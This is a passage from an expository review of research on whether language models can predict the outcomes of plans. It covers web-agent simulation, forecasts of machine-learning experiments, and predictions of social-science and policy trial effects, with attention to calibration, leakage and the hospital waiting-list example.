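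Accuracy also falls as the simulated world gets more complicated. In *MechReasoner* (2026), a benchmark built on an exact simulator of simple physical mechanisms, GPT-5.5 scored between 19.6 and 75.0 points lower on the most complex cases than on the simplest, depending on the type of question. The prompts contained all the information needed to answer, since an ordinary program that read the same text answered all 1,120 questions correctly.

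A critic can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason, which matters if people use the critique to repair the plan. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) removed one necessary fact from long chains of logical deduction and asked models whether the conclusion still followed. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 conclusions, but its reasoning summaries named the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, it blamed facts that could be proved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of 100 conclusions that did follow, much as GPT-4 had rejected good colourings three years earlier.

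*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) found that logic problems requiring far more work from a conventional solver were not consistently the ones language models got wrong, so solver effort does not reliably predict which verdicts to distrust. Changing how a problem was presented without changing its logic also sharply altered one model's verdicts.

### Simulating an action before taking it

Agents that use websites face a problem closer to the hospital's, because they can't try some actions, such as submitting an order, and then undo them. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that describes the result of each possible action in words before choosing one.

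In WebDreamer's worked example, GPT-4o proposes several actions and discards any that look irrelevant, leaving three: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. For each one, it briefly describes how the page would change, proposes a sensible next action on that predicted page, and describes the result. GPT-4o then rates each two-step prediction 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 if it would have gone wrong. WebDreamer generates several of these predictions per action and averages their ratings. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8 (as it would from three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5), so the agent clicks it. The agent then repeats the process from the real page.

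In the main experiments, the agent looked only one action ahead because that worked best. The table shows the share of tasks it completed on three benchmarks. The first uses copies of websites, and the other two use live websites.

| What predicts the results of actions | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent acts directly) | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
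| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| The same small model, trained on page changes | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

These are 2024 models, so the absolute rates are out of date, and the samples are small enough that the gain on Mind2Web-Live is only about five tasks. The last two rows still show that the benefit came partly from the quality of the predictions, not just from giving the agent an extra round of thought. Before training, the small model's predictions were no better than having none on two of the three benchmarks. After training on 3.1 million examples of how pages change, it added four or five points on all three. On Online-Mind2Web, though, even the untrained model beat acting directly by five points, so some of the gain there probably came from simply comparing several options.

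Gu and colleagues also let an agent try actions for real on the copied websites, which could be reset afterwards. This agent completed 26.2% of tasks, so simulation in words gave about 70% of the benefit of real trials. The simulation took roughly a quarter of the time. Software agents can often run their code in a copy of the system, so they have less need to predict the result. In concurrent work, Chae and colleagues (2025) also had web agents simulate results in text, but they trained the predictors on smaller amounts of data from the particular environment.

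In a later method, *As Expected?* (2026), the agent writes down what an action should achieve, takes the action, and compares the result with that prediction. If they don't match, the agent stops before the error can spread. The comparison has to check the action's effect, since an action can run without errors and still not do what the agent wanted. A log of these comparisons would also give a trust the past predictions and results it needs to decide how far to shrink a critic's scores.

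### Fixed rules, stated goals and no reactions

The prompt for each planning problem contains all the rules, so a critic that applies them carefully will be right. But nobody can write out all the preconditions and effects of sending an expert team into a hospital. Lu and colleagues found that checking brought larger gains on logic and maths problems than on factual questions. Several of the logic and maths problems take much less work to check than to solve, while checking a factual answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. Forecasting a waiting list is more like answering the factual questions.

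The goal in these tests is also explicit, and a plan either reaches it or doesn't. A critic that perfectly separates valid plans from invalid ones may still be unable to tell which of two valid plans is better. The task in *ACPBench Hard* closest to ranking asks for an action that brings the goal closer, and o1-preview gave one 80% of the time. Even in that task, the written goal is complete. By contrast, a hospital that asks for a shorter waiting list also wants patients to be able to get referrals, even if it doesn't say so.

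Finally, blocks stay where they are until the hand moves them, so a plan's outcome is the same as its effect. A critic therefore can't credit a plan with a change that would have happened anyway, as the critic that favoured hospital E did when the hospital's list was already going to shrink. Blocks also don't respond to being moved. In contrast, if an expert team shortens the wait for surgery, family doctors may start referring patients they would otherwise have treated themselves, and the list may grow again. Even a perfect record in Blocksworld wouldn't show that a critic can predict such responses.

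## Predicting machine-learning experiments before they are run

Predicting machine-learning experiments tests plan critics on a problem much closer to the hospital's. A researcher starts with a program that trains a model whose score is known. The researcher usually has many ideas for improving the score but only enough computing time to try a few. Each idea is a small plan, and running it produces one measured result. Every idea starts from the same program, so the change in score is the idea's effect, apart from random variation between runs. Unlike in Blocksworld, nobody can work out the result from written rules.

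Judging machine-learning ideas is still easier than judging hospital plans, because the score is the whole goal, nobody reacts to the change, and a failed idea wastes only computing time. A critic that can't rank these ideas probably can't rank hospital plans, but success here wouldn't show that it can.

### Ratings before and after the work

The usual way to judge a research idea is to ask experts to rate it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings predict ratings of the finished work. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each project took about 103 hours. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished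 work on 10-point scales like those earlier reviewers had used for the proposals.

Before the ideas were tested, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The AI's ideas clearly fell further, though the final difference between the groups could be due to chance. Within each group, the early effectiveness ratings barely correlated with the later ones (0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones). With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the study doesn't rule out that the reviewers had some skill at predicting results.

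These raters were people, so the result isn't direct evidence about language models. But many reviewers assumed in their comments that the idea would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". That judges how valuable the idea would be if it succeeded, but leaves out the chance of failure. A language model could make the same mistake, and a rating of 8 out of 10 alone wouldn't show it.

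### Picking the better of two ideas

Asking which of two ideas will get better results removes this ambiguity. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,585 pairs of competing methods from conference papers. In each pair, at least one method appeared after the models' training data ended. The models read descriptions of the methods without results and predicted which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, and reasoning models such as o3 did about as well, even when they could read earlier papers. After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, GPT-4.1 got 77%. On 45 pairs about language models, the tuned system got 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for majority votes among five researchers who knew the topic.

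Papers usually report that their own method wins, so a system could score well by spotting the newer method. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy on pairs where the newer method had won and pairs where it had lost, and found little difference. They also tested the system on unpublished work, using ideas from the collection that Si's team drew on. It correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

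The paper describes the untuned models as no better than random guessing, which may understate their skill. It asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Under this rule, a model that made a new random guess each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first idea would score zero. A score near 50% could come from a model with no skill that picks the same idea in either order, or from a model with some skill whose pick often changes with the order. For example, if GPT-4.1 had picked the same idea both times on 80% of the pairs, its overall 51.9% would mean that it was right on 65% of those.

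Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the same rule and put chance at 25%. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of many methods on one benchmark, and trained two models with 8 billion parameters. Training raised the better model's accuracy from about 25% to 77.1%, while GPT-5, with no special training, got 61.1%. The trained model was right on 71% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in results and about 85% of the rest, as one would expect if it had learned something about quality. GPT-5 was no more accurate when the gap was larger.

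The trained models did less well on unfamiliar material. On Wen's pairs, the best variant got 67.5%, about ten points below Wen's own tuned system. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, every model that Mule and colleagues tested stayed below 50%, including GPT-5, though this set included near-ties, which the main one left out. A critic whose choices are fairly good can still give worthless explanations. The variant that did best on Wen's pairs learned to give poor ones, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date.

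### Forecasting the size of the change

A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either idea is worth running, so Bansal and colleagues asked for a predicted score. They used eight past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three models started from a middling program for each contest. Each model made four separate changes to the program, then two separate changes to each result, which gave 12 ideas per model and contest. Removing failures left 269 ideas.

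Five models then received the program, its score, the idea and the exact change to the code, and predicted the new score. To combine results across contests, the researchers divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes in that contest.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Predicted change per unit of real change | Real change per unit of predicted change (calculated) |
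|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five models predicted whether the score would rise or fall better than always answering "fall", which would have been right at most about 57% of the time. But the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would make the score worse. If all the ideas were meant to help, their effects would probably vary less, which would lower the correlations. Even when Kimi K3 tried to improve the score, it succeeded only 52% of the time.

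Accuracy varied by contest. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. With about 34 ideas per contest, one or two large changes can move these figures a lot. Still, a good record on one kind of task is poor evidence of accuracy on another. More reasoning raised R² for the three strongest models (from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5) and made little difference for the other two.

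Two of the ideas show that a forecast can get the direction of a change wrong, or can accurately predict a gain that has no practical use. In the dog-breed contest, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in the penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small, intending to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ. In a contest about which online requests for free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that records whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. But a request presumably has a known giver only if somebody sent a pizza, so the input reveals the outcome. It raises the contest score but would be useless for judging a request that nobody has answered yet.

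Critics might also favour their own plans. To test this, Bansal and colleagues measured how far each model's forecast for an idea exceeded its usual forecasts, then compared this with the other four models' forecasts for the same idea. This controls for both the idea's quality and the model's general optimism. Models were more optimistic about their own ideas by only 0.01σ on average (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ). So a lab may not need to stop a model from judging its own proposals, at least when the model is forecasting a measurable score. The test doesn't detect errors that all five models share.

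### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Bansal's team concluded that the models underestimate large changes, since even the best model forecast a gain of only about 1.2σ for an idea that actually gained 2σ. That is misleading for anyone who uses the forecasts.

Suppose each result is the sum of a part that a forecaster could predict and an equally variable part that it could not. An ideal forecaster predicts the first part exactly. Among the ideas that gained 2 points, the predictable part averages 1 point and the rest is due to luck, so the forecasts for these ideas average 1 point and look too small. But when this forecaster predicts a gain of 1 point, the actual gain averages 1 point, and no forecaster with the same information could do better.

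The two ways of comparing forecasts with results have different slopes. If r is the correlation, s_p the standard deviation of the predictions and s_a that of the actual changes, then

predicted change per unit of real change = r × s_p/s_a,

real change per unit of predicted change = r × s_a/s_p.

Multiplying the two slopes gives r², which is R². For an ideal forecaster the second slope is 1, so the first must equal R². For Opus 5.5, dividing the R² of 0.49 by the first slope of 0.61 gives a second slope of about 0.80.

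The last column of the table shows the result of the same division for every model, calculated here from the paper's figures because the paper doesn't report it. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1σ, the real gain averaged about 0.8σ, so it slightly overstated changes in both directions. The other four models overstated them more. The usual regression formula gives a margin of error of about 0.1 for Opus 5.5, though a few extreme results could make the true margin wider. Random variation in the measured scores doesn't explain the overstatement, because it lowers R² and the first slope by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged.

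Multiplying the forecasts by 0.80 would correct them better than dividing them by 0.61, which a developer who accepted the paper's conclusion might try. Dividing by 0.61 would turn a forecast of 1σ into 1.64σ, about twice the gain that actually follows.

### How much of the result is luck

Bansal's team ran each idea only once, so chance affected the results and even a perfect critic would have had an R² below 1. If chance accounted for a fifth of the variation, for instance, the highest possible R² would be 0.80, and 0.49 would be closer to the maximum than it seems.

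Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this limit in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark has models design a series of experiments while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. They took 1,173 experiments from these runs and asked models to predict each score, given the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an average error of 0.608. By repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each, they estimated that a perfect forecaster would still have an error of 0.211.

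The models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. The remaining gap is probably somewhat smaller than it appears, because the repeated runs didn't include differences in how the coding agent implements the same description. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate the trend and expect models to close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

Partly accurate predictions can still be very useful when a model can learn from each result. Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the computing time, although the interval around that estimate is wide. Models were worse than experts at recognising lucky results, though. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent that doesn't repeat experiments can base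 its next ideas on a lucky result, and anyone who later gives its results to a critic may be presenting that lucky result as evidence.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four benchmark tasks with the scoring method hidden, telling them only that somebody would score their final work. The models' efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Most plans outside machine learning also lack a clear measure of success.

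### What past records add

Giving a model past results can improve its forecasts more than switching to a better model can. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 hours of computing on H100 AI chips. The experiments covered nine "environments", each with a starting system and a fixed way to score changes to it. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from new changes, first without and then with the results of earlier experiments in its prompt. The researchers also tried a simple nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain.

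| Environment | Past results supplied | Spearman, no records | Spearman, nearest neighbours | Spearman, Opus 5 with records | Reduction in Opus 5's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 75% |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 85% |
| Improving a model's maths | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Training a model to write code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 62% |
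| Speeding up text generation | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 30% |

On average, records raised the Spearman correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Under the Gaussian selection model, that increases the share of the available gain captured from about half to about three-quarters. The researchers also measured regret directly, as the gap between the best of 16 candidates and the best of the three that Opus 5 picked to run. Records reduced regret by an average of 58.2%.

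The absolute reductions in regret were sometimes small. In the first environment, the score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of text, and lower is better. Picking at random gave a regret of 0.0132 bits. Opus 5 cut this to 0.0028 without records and to 0.0007 with them, so most of the benefit came from using any competent critic. Both of Opus 5's figures are smaller than the variation between identical runs with different random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.0054.

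Opus 5 also ranked the changes there much better than it forecast them. With records, its ranking became nearly perfect, but its average forecast error fell only from 0.029 to 0.020 bits.

Wang and colleagues compared adding records with using a better model or more reasoning in the same environment. Across 13 models, Spearman correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best model without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

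This comparison favours records, because the critic had 320 results from the same system it was judging. Many of the new changes probably resembled old ones, since nearest-neighbour matching alone reached 0.78. No hospital has tried 320 plans for its waiting list, but it might have reports from other hospitals. A second test is therefore more relevant, because its records came only from other environments. For each of five systems that train small language models, Opus 5 received 244 results from the other four, with close copies of the test changes removed. The records raised its average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 and reduced its average regret by 52.2%. Nearest-neighbour matching averaged 0.36, much worse than Opus 5 without records.

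One change to Nanochat, a system for training small chat models, shows why matching failed. The change was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Most of the similar changes in the other environments had helped, so nearest-neighbour matching predicted a gain of 0.018 bits. Adding a good optimizer may help a system that lacks one, but Nanochat already used Muon, so this was a different experiment. The score got worse by 0.036 bits. Opus 5, with no records and only a description of the starting system, had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035 bits.

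A hospital trust could make the same mistake by copying a referral scheme from other hospitals when its own specialists already screen referrals. Records help a critic that also understands the starting point. For Nanochat, records from elsewhere raised Opus 5's correlation from 0.57 to 0.71, while nearest-neighbour matching on the same records had a correlation of −0.17. The records didn't help everywhere, as Opus 5's regret rose slightly in an environment called Marin.

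The advantage lasted over several rounds of research. When Opus 5 chose three experiments in each of eight rounds, starting with records from the same environment raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, and starting with records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. Scoring 16 candidates with forecasts cost about $6.30, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from training runs already in progress. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, they showed models the first fifth of a run and asked them to predict the rest. Adding related runs to the prompt reduced the error by 39% on loss curves, which track a model's mistakes during training. Letting the models search the literature and run code added little.

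Fine-tuning is another way to give a critic past results, and the resulting skill also seems partly specific to what the critic was trained on. Mule's models lost much of their accuracy outside their own field. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 programs from 17 Kaggle contests and the programs' printed output. The model correctly predicted the output of new programs from the same contests 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. On three contests left out of its training, its accuracy was 53.3%, still ahead of the larger models but by much less.

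### When to stop predicting and run the experiment

A critic that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong makes it possible to reserve real trials for those cases. MLE-World first predicts how a program will end, for example normally or with a particular kind of error. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely ending. Its predictions were much less accurate for the fifth of programs with the lowest confidence than for the fifth with the highest.

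An agent writes several candidate programs, MLE-World predicts their outputs, and the agent picks one. The rule for what to do next depends on the prediction:

- If confidence is below a threshold, run the program. For a predicted success the threshold was 0.50, and for a predicted failure it was 0.56 or 0.83, depending on how the agent picked the candidate.
- If the predicted score would be the best so far, run the program however confident the prediction is.
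- If the program would probably exceed its time limit, don't run it.
- Otherwise, accept the prediction and use it to write the next program.

The thresholds differ because failures are quick to check. A faulty program usually crashes within seconds and returns the exact error, while a successful one may train for hours. The second condition is a sensible defence against the optimizer's curse, because the agent always tests the candidate with the best predicted score by running it before submitting it.

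Compared with running every chosen program, the confidence rule saved 30% to 40% of the running time, and the change in final results was mostly within the noise. Ko and colleagues also found that, for one method of picking candidates, the rule used 19% less running time than skipping runs at random and achieved a similar result, so the confidence score added information.

Under this rule, the agent never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will run out of time, which is the outcome MLE-World was worst at predicting. If the prediction is wrong, nobody finds out, and a good idea may be lost. Running a small random sample of the rejected programs would show how often this happens.

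Choosing experiments also differs from choosing a plan that people must live with, because a researcher can discard a failed experiment. Wang's team used a prompt that requests the median gain of a single run, and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a similar one. An idea with a 40% chance of a large gain and a 60% chance of none has a median gain of zero, but it may still be the best experiment to try. One version of Ko's agent therefore gives uncertain candidates a bonus, which raised its average position on the contest leaderboards from the 39th percentile to the 45th in a controlled comparison. A hospital has to live with the results of its plans, so uncertainty should often count against them.

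Another option is to start several experiments and stop the weak ones early. In one set of runs, Zhao and colleagues changed the code in ways that took effect only after the first fifth of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of each change and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs, while picking the current leader was right 46% of the time. The pairs came from a single set of related runs, so they amount to fewer than 36 independent tests.

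Both models also predicted smooth loss curves about as well as the best curve-fitting method, and were clearly better on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But no method reliably distinguished runs that would eventually fail from healthy ones, even when given the first fifth of the run. This is discouraging for a hospital that plans to try a scheme for a month and then decide, because a trial period helps only if the early signs of failure are visible.

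## Predicting the effects of policies and treatments on people

Patients and doctors react to attempts to change their behaviour, unlike a machine-learning program. If a hospital texts patients a reminder, some will ignore it and others will cancel an appointment they would otherwise have missed. Randomised experiments can measure the overall effect.

Several teams have compared language models' predictions with the results of such experiments, and their findings seem to conflict. In one study, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at more than 0.8. In another, a payment had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, but four models' estimates of its effect ranged from −5 to 45 points.

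### Simulated survey participants

A language model can predict the results of an experiment by simulating its participants' answers. In a 2026 *Nature* study, a team led by the psychology researcher Ashwini Ashokkumar used GPT-4 to do this for 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants in total and measured 469 effects. The team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text that participants in one condition had read, and the survey question, then asked how that person would answer. They averaged the answers for each condition and took the difference between two averages as the predicted effect.

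Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the predictions. Across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had hypotheses, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.81. Over the whole archive, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

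Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so Ashokkumar's team looked separately at experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, and the correlation stayed high. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for all 476 effects then in the archive and 0.90 for the unpublished ones. Recall of published results therefore can't explain most of GPT-4's success.

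The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If a message shifts opinion by 0.1, a forecast of 0.2 is as far off as a forecast of zero. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's squared errors were only 10% smaller than those from always predicting zero. When they multiplied its predictions for each experiment by a correction factor estimated from the other experiments, the squared errors were 66% smaller than those from predicting zero. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the predictions, so a hospital could still use the uncorrected forecasts to choose between two reminder texts, but not to decide whether either is worth sending.

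Small effects also make it easy for a simulation to look accurate. Shao and colleagues tested whether each prediction was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but predicting no effect every time passed on 72. GPT-4 also passed on 16 comparisons where predicting no effect failed. This is better evidence for GPT-4, because a simulator that ignored the treatments would have done so by luck on only one or two.

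Ashokkumar's team also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy is a very large experiment, usually in the field, that tests many treatments at once on the same outcome. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had for the surveys, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

### Predicting only the direction

Some tests of field experiments require less of the model. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, the model read how the researchers had run the experiment and chose among the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. For example, the choices might be that housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or make no difference. The model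 chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

That figure probably overstates the model's skill at judging plans. The experiments dated from 2000 to 2024, so the model may have read about many of them. Published papers also tend to report that a treatment had an effect, which makes the "no relationship" option easier to rule out. When the researchers repeated each question, the model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking it again would correct few of its mistakes. The failures were concentrated in experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

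Many plans also go through committees before they affect anyone. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o deliberate as equals or advise a leader who made the decision. The tasks came from an earlier experiment on foreign-policy judgment. In one task, describing the same options in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved makes people more willing to take a risk. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five directions 11% of the time. The tasks also test well-known biases, so a model could know the expected direction without predicting anything about the discussion.

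### Forecasting trials from their protocols

A model can also forecast an effect without role-playing the people involved. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. One question was how a group of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions and GPT-6 Astra checked them, and neither saw the results.

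Vivalt scored each model only on papers whose results first appeared after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. She expressed the effects in standard deviations of the outcome, squared each forecast's error, and gave each paper equal weight in the average. Measured effects include random variation from the choice of participants, so she also subtracted that variation from the errors for the 19 papers where she could estimate it.

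| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's error was 39% smaller than the error from predicting the other papers' average effect, or 55% smaller after the adjustment. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these reductions would correspond to correlations of about 0.62 and 0.74. Astra's forecasts were also roughly the right size. The reported effect rose by about 0.86 units for each unit Astra predicted, so Astra exaggerated much less than GPT-4 did when playing survey respondents.

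The typical forecast was closer than these averages suggest. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, but a few papers that it forecast badly raised the mean to 0.098. For comparison, Vivalt used an older dataset of hers to predict each paper's result from other papers on the same intervention and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, with a median error of 0.093. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ, but a hospital that relies on the average result from other hospitals may be using a worse forecast than a model could give it.

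Leakage is the main threat to a result like this, and Vivalt tried to rule it out. The models had no search tools. She looked for earlier disclosures in conference programmes, seminar abstracts, authors' websites and news reports, and excluded a whole paper if any of its results had appeared too early. She also asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers she kept but recognised some from the papers she had excluded, so the question can catch at least some leaks.

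Removing any single paper left Astra's mean squared error between 0.018 and 0.022, but this stability is weak evidence that the model hadn't memorised results. If a model had memorised a paper's results, its error on that paper would be close to zero, so removing the paper would barely change an average driven by large errors. Vivalt therefore removed the papers each model had forecast best, one after another, until about half were gone. The models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

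The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, was clearly overconfident. Predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a hospital could use the ranges to identify the less predictable plans and try those on a small scale first.

These trials are probably easier to forecast than most plans. Researchers had described them in detail, and models tended to do better when the description was longer. A two-page proposal for a referral scheme would give a critic much less detail. Vivalt could also score only a small selection of her questions. Of the 14,103 she started with, 1,459 had a matching result that she could convert to standard units and that passed her checks.

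### Imitating people without predicting effects

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated the participants in two field trials of COVID-19 vaccination, both of which verified vaccinations in official records. The Swedish trial tested the payment mentioned earlier, which was 200 kronor, and four other changes, such as giving people information. The trial in rural Ghana tested a low and a high cash incentive and a health message. For each participant, a model read a description of the person and the treatment they had received, and returned the probability that they got vaccinated.

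The models did badly when they weren't trained on the trials themselves. Batistoni's team fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. These models produced the estimates of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the effect of the payment. Part of the problem was that the training data contained only two cash incentives with a measured effect on behaviour. One had raised vaccination by one point, and a labelling error made the other seem to lower it by 14. The result is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

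Next, the team trained the models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants and tested them on others. The simulated vaccination rates became realistic, and the wild estimates disappeared. In the Swedish pilot, however, the payment group's vaccination rate happened to be only 1.6 points above the control group's. The models learned the pilot's random error along with its real pattern, so they estimated an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points, when the effect among the remaining participants was 4.7.

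In Ghana the pilot was even less reliable, because it covered only ten or eleven villages per treatment. In the pilot data, the high cash incentive appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points, while elsewhere it raised vaccination by 11.2. The models mostly memorised which of the named villages had high vaccination rates, which helped little with villages they had not seen.

A test of ordinary size can't easily detect such a failure. In Sweden, the pilot-trained models had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 2.3 to 3.0 points, and a forecast of no effect had an error of 2.3. Chance variation among the human participants could by itself produce an error of up to 3.5, so a model that had learned the effects could get the same score as one that had learned nothing about them.

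The trial's questionnaire had four items on attitudes to vaccines. The pilot-trained Swedish models used them to reduce the squared error of their individual predictions by 15% to 17%, but a simple regression on the same items did as well.

A model can predict individuals well but a treatment's effects badly, because people differ from one another far more than a treatment changes them. Suppose a model has accurate data on everyone's attitudes but predicts that the payment has no effect, when it adds 5 percentage points to everyone's chance of vaccination. Its squared error for the people offered the payment rises by 0.05², or 0.0025. In Sweden, separating likely vaccinators from unlikely ones reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.04, more than ten times as much. A developer who selects models by how well they predict individuals will therefore learn little about how well they predict the treatment's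 effect.

Selecting them this way can even make predictions of effects worse. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 participants in a trial of 11 climate interventions in 62 countries. The models' average error on individual answers was only 7% larger than that of regressions fitted to the human data, but their errors on treatment effects were more than twice as large.

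Li and Ji then compared prompts using only the control group, as a developer would have to do before a trial. Showing the models answers from similar people gave the most accurate individual predictions, but it increased the error in predicted treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason from a psychological theory of environmental behaviour reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations, but a developer judging prompts by individual accuracy would not have consistently chosen this one.

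### Why the results differ

Vivalt used much stronger models than Batistoni's team or Li and Ji did. This matters, because in her comparison GPT-5.1's error was 40% larger than Astra's. But model strength isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4 is older than most of the models that failed.

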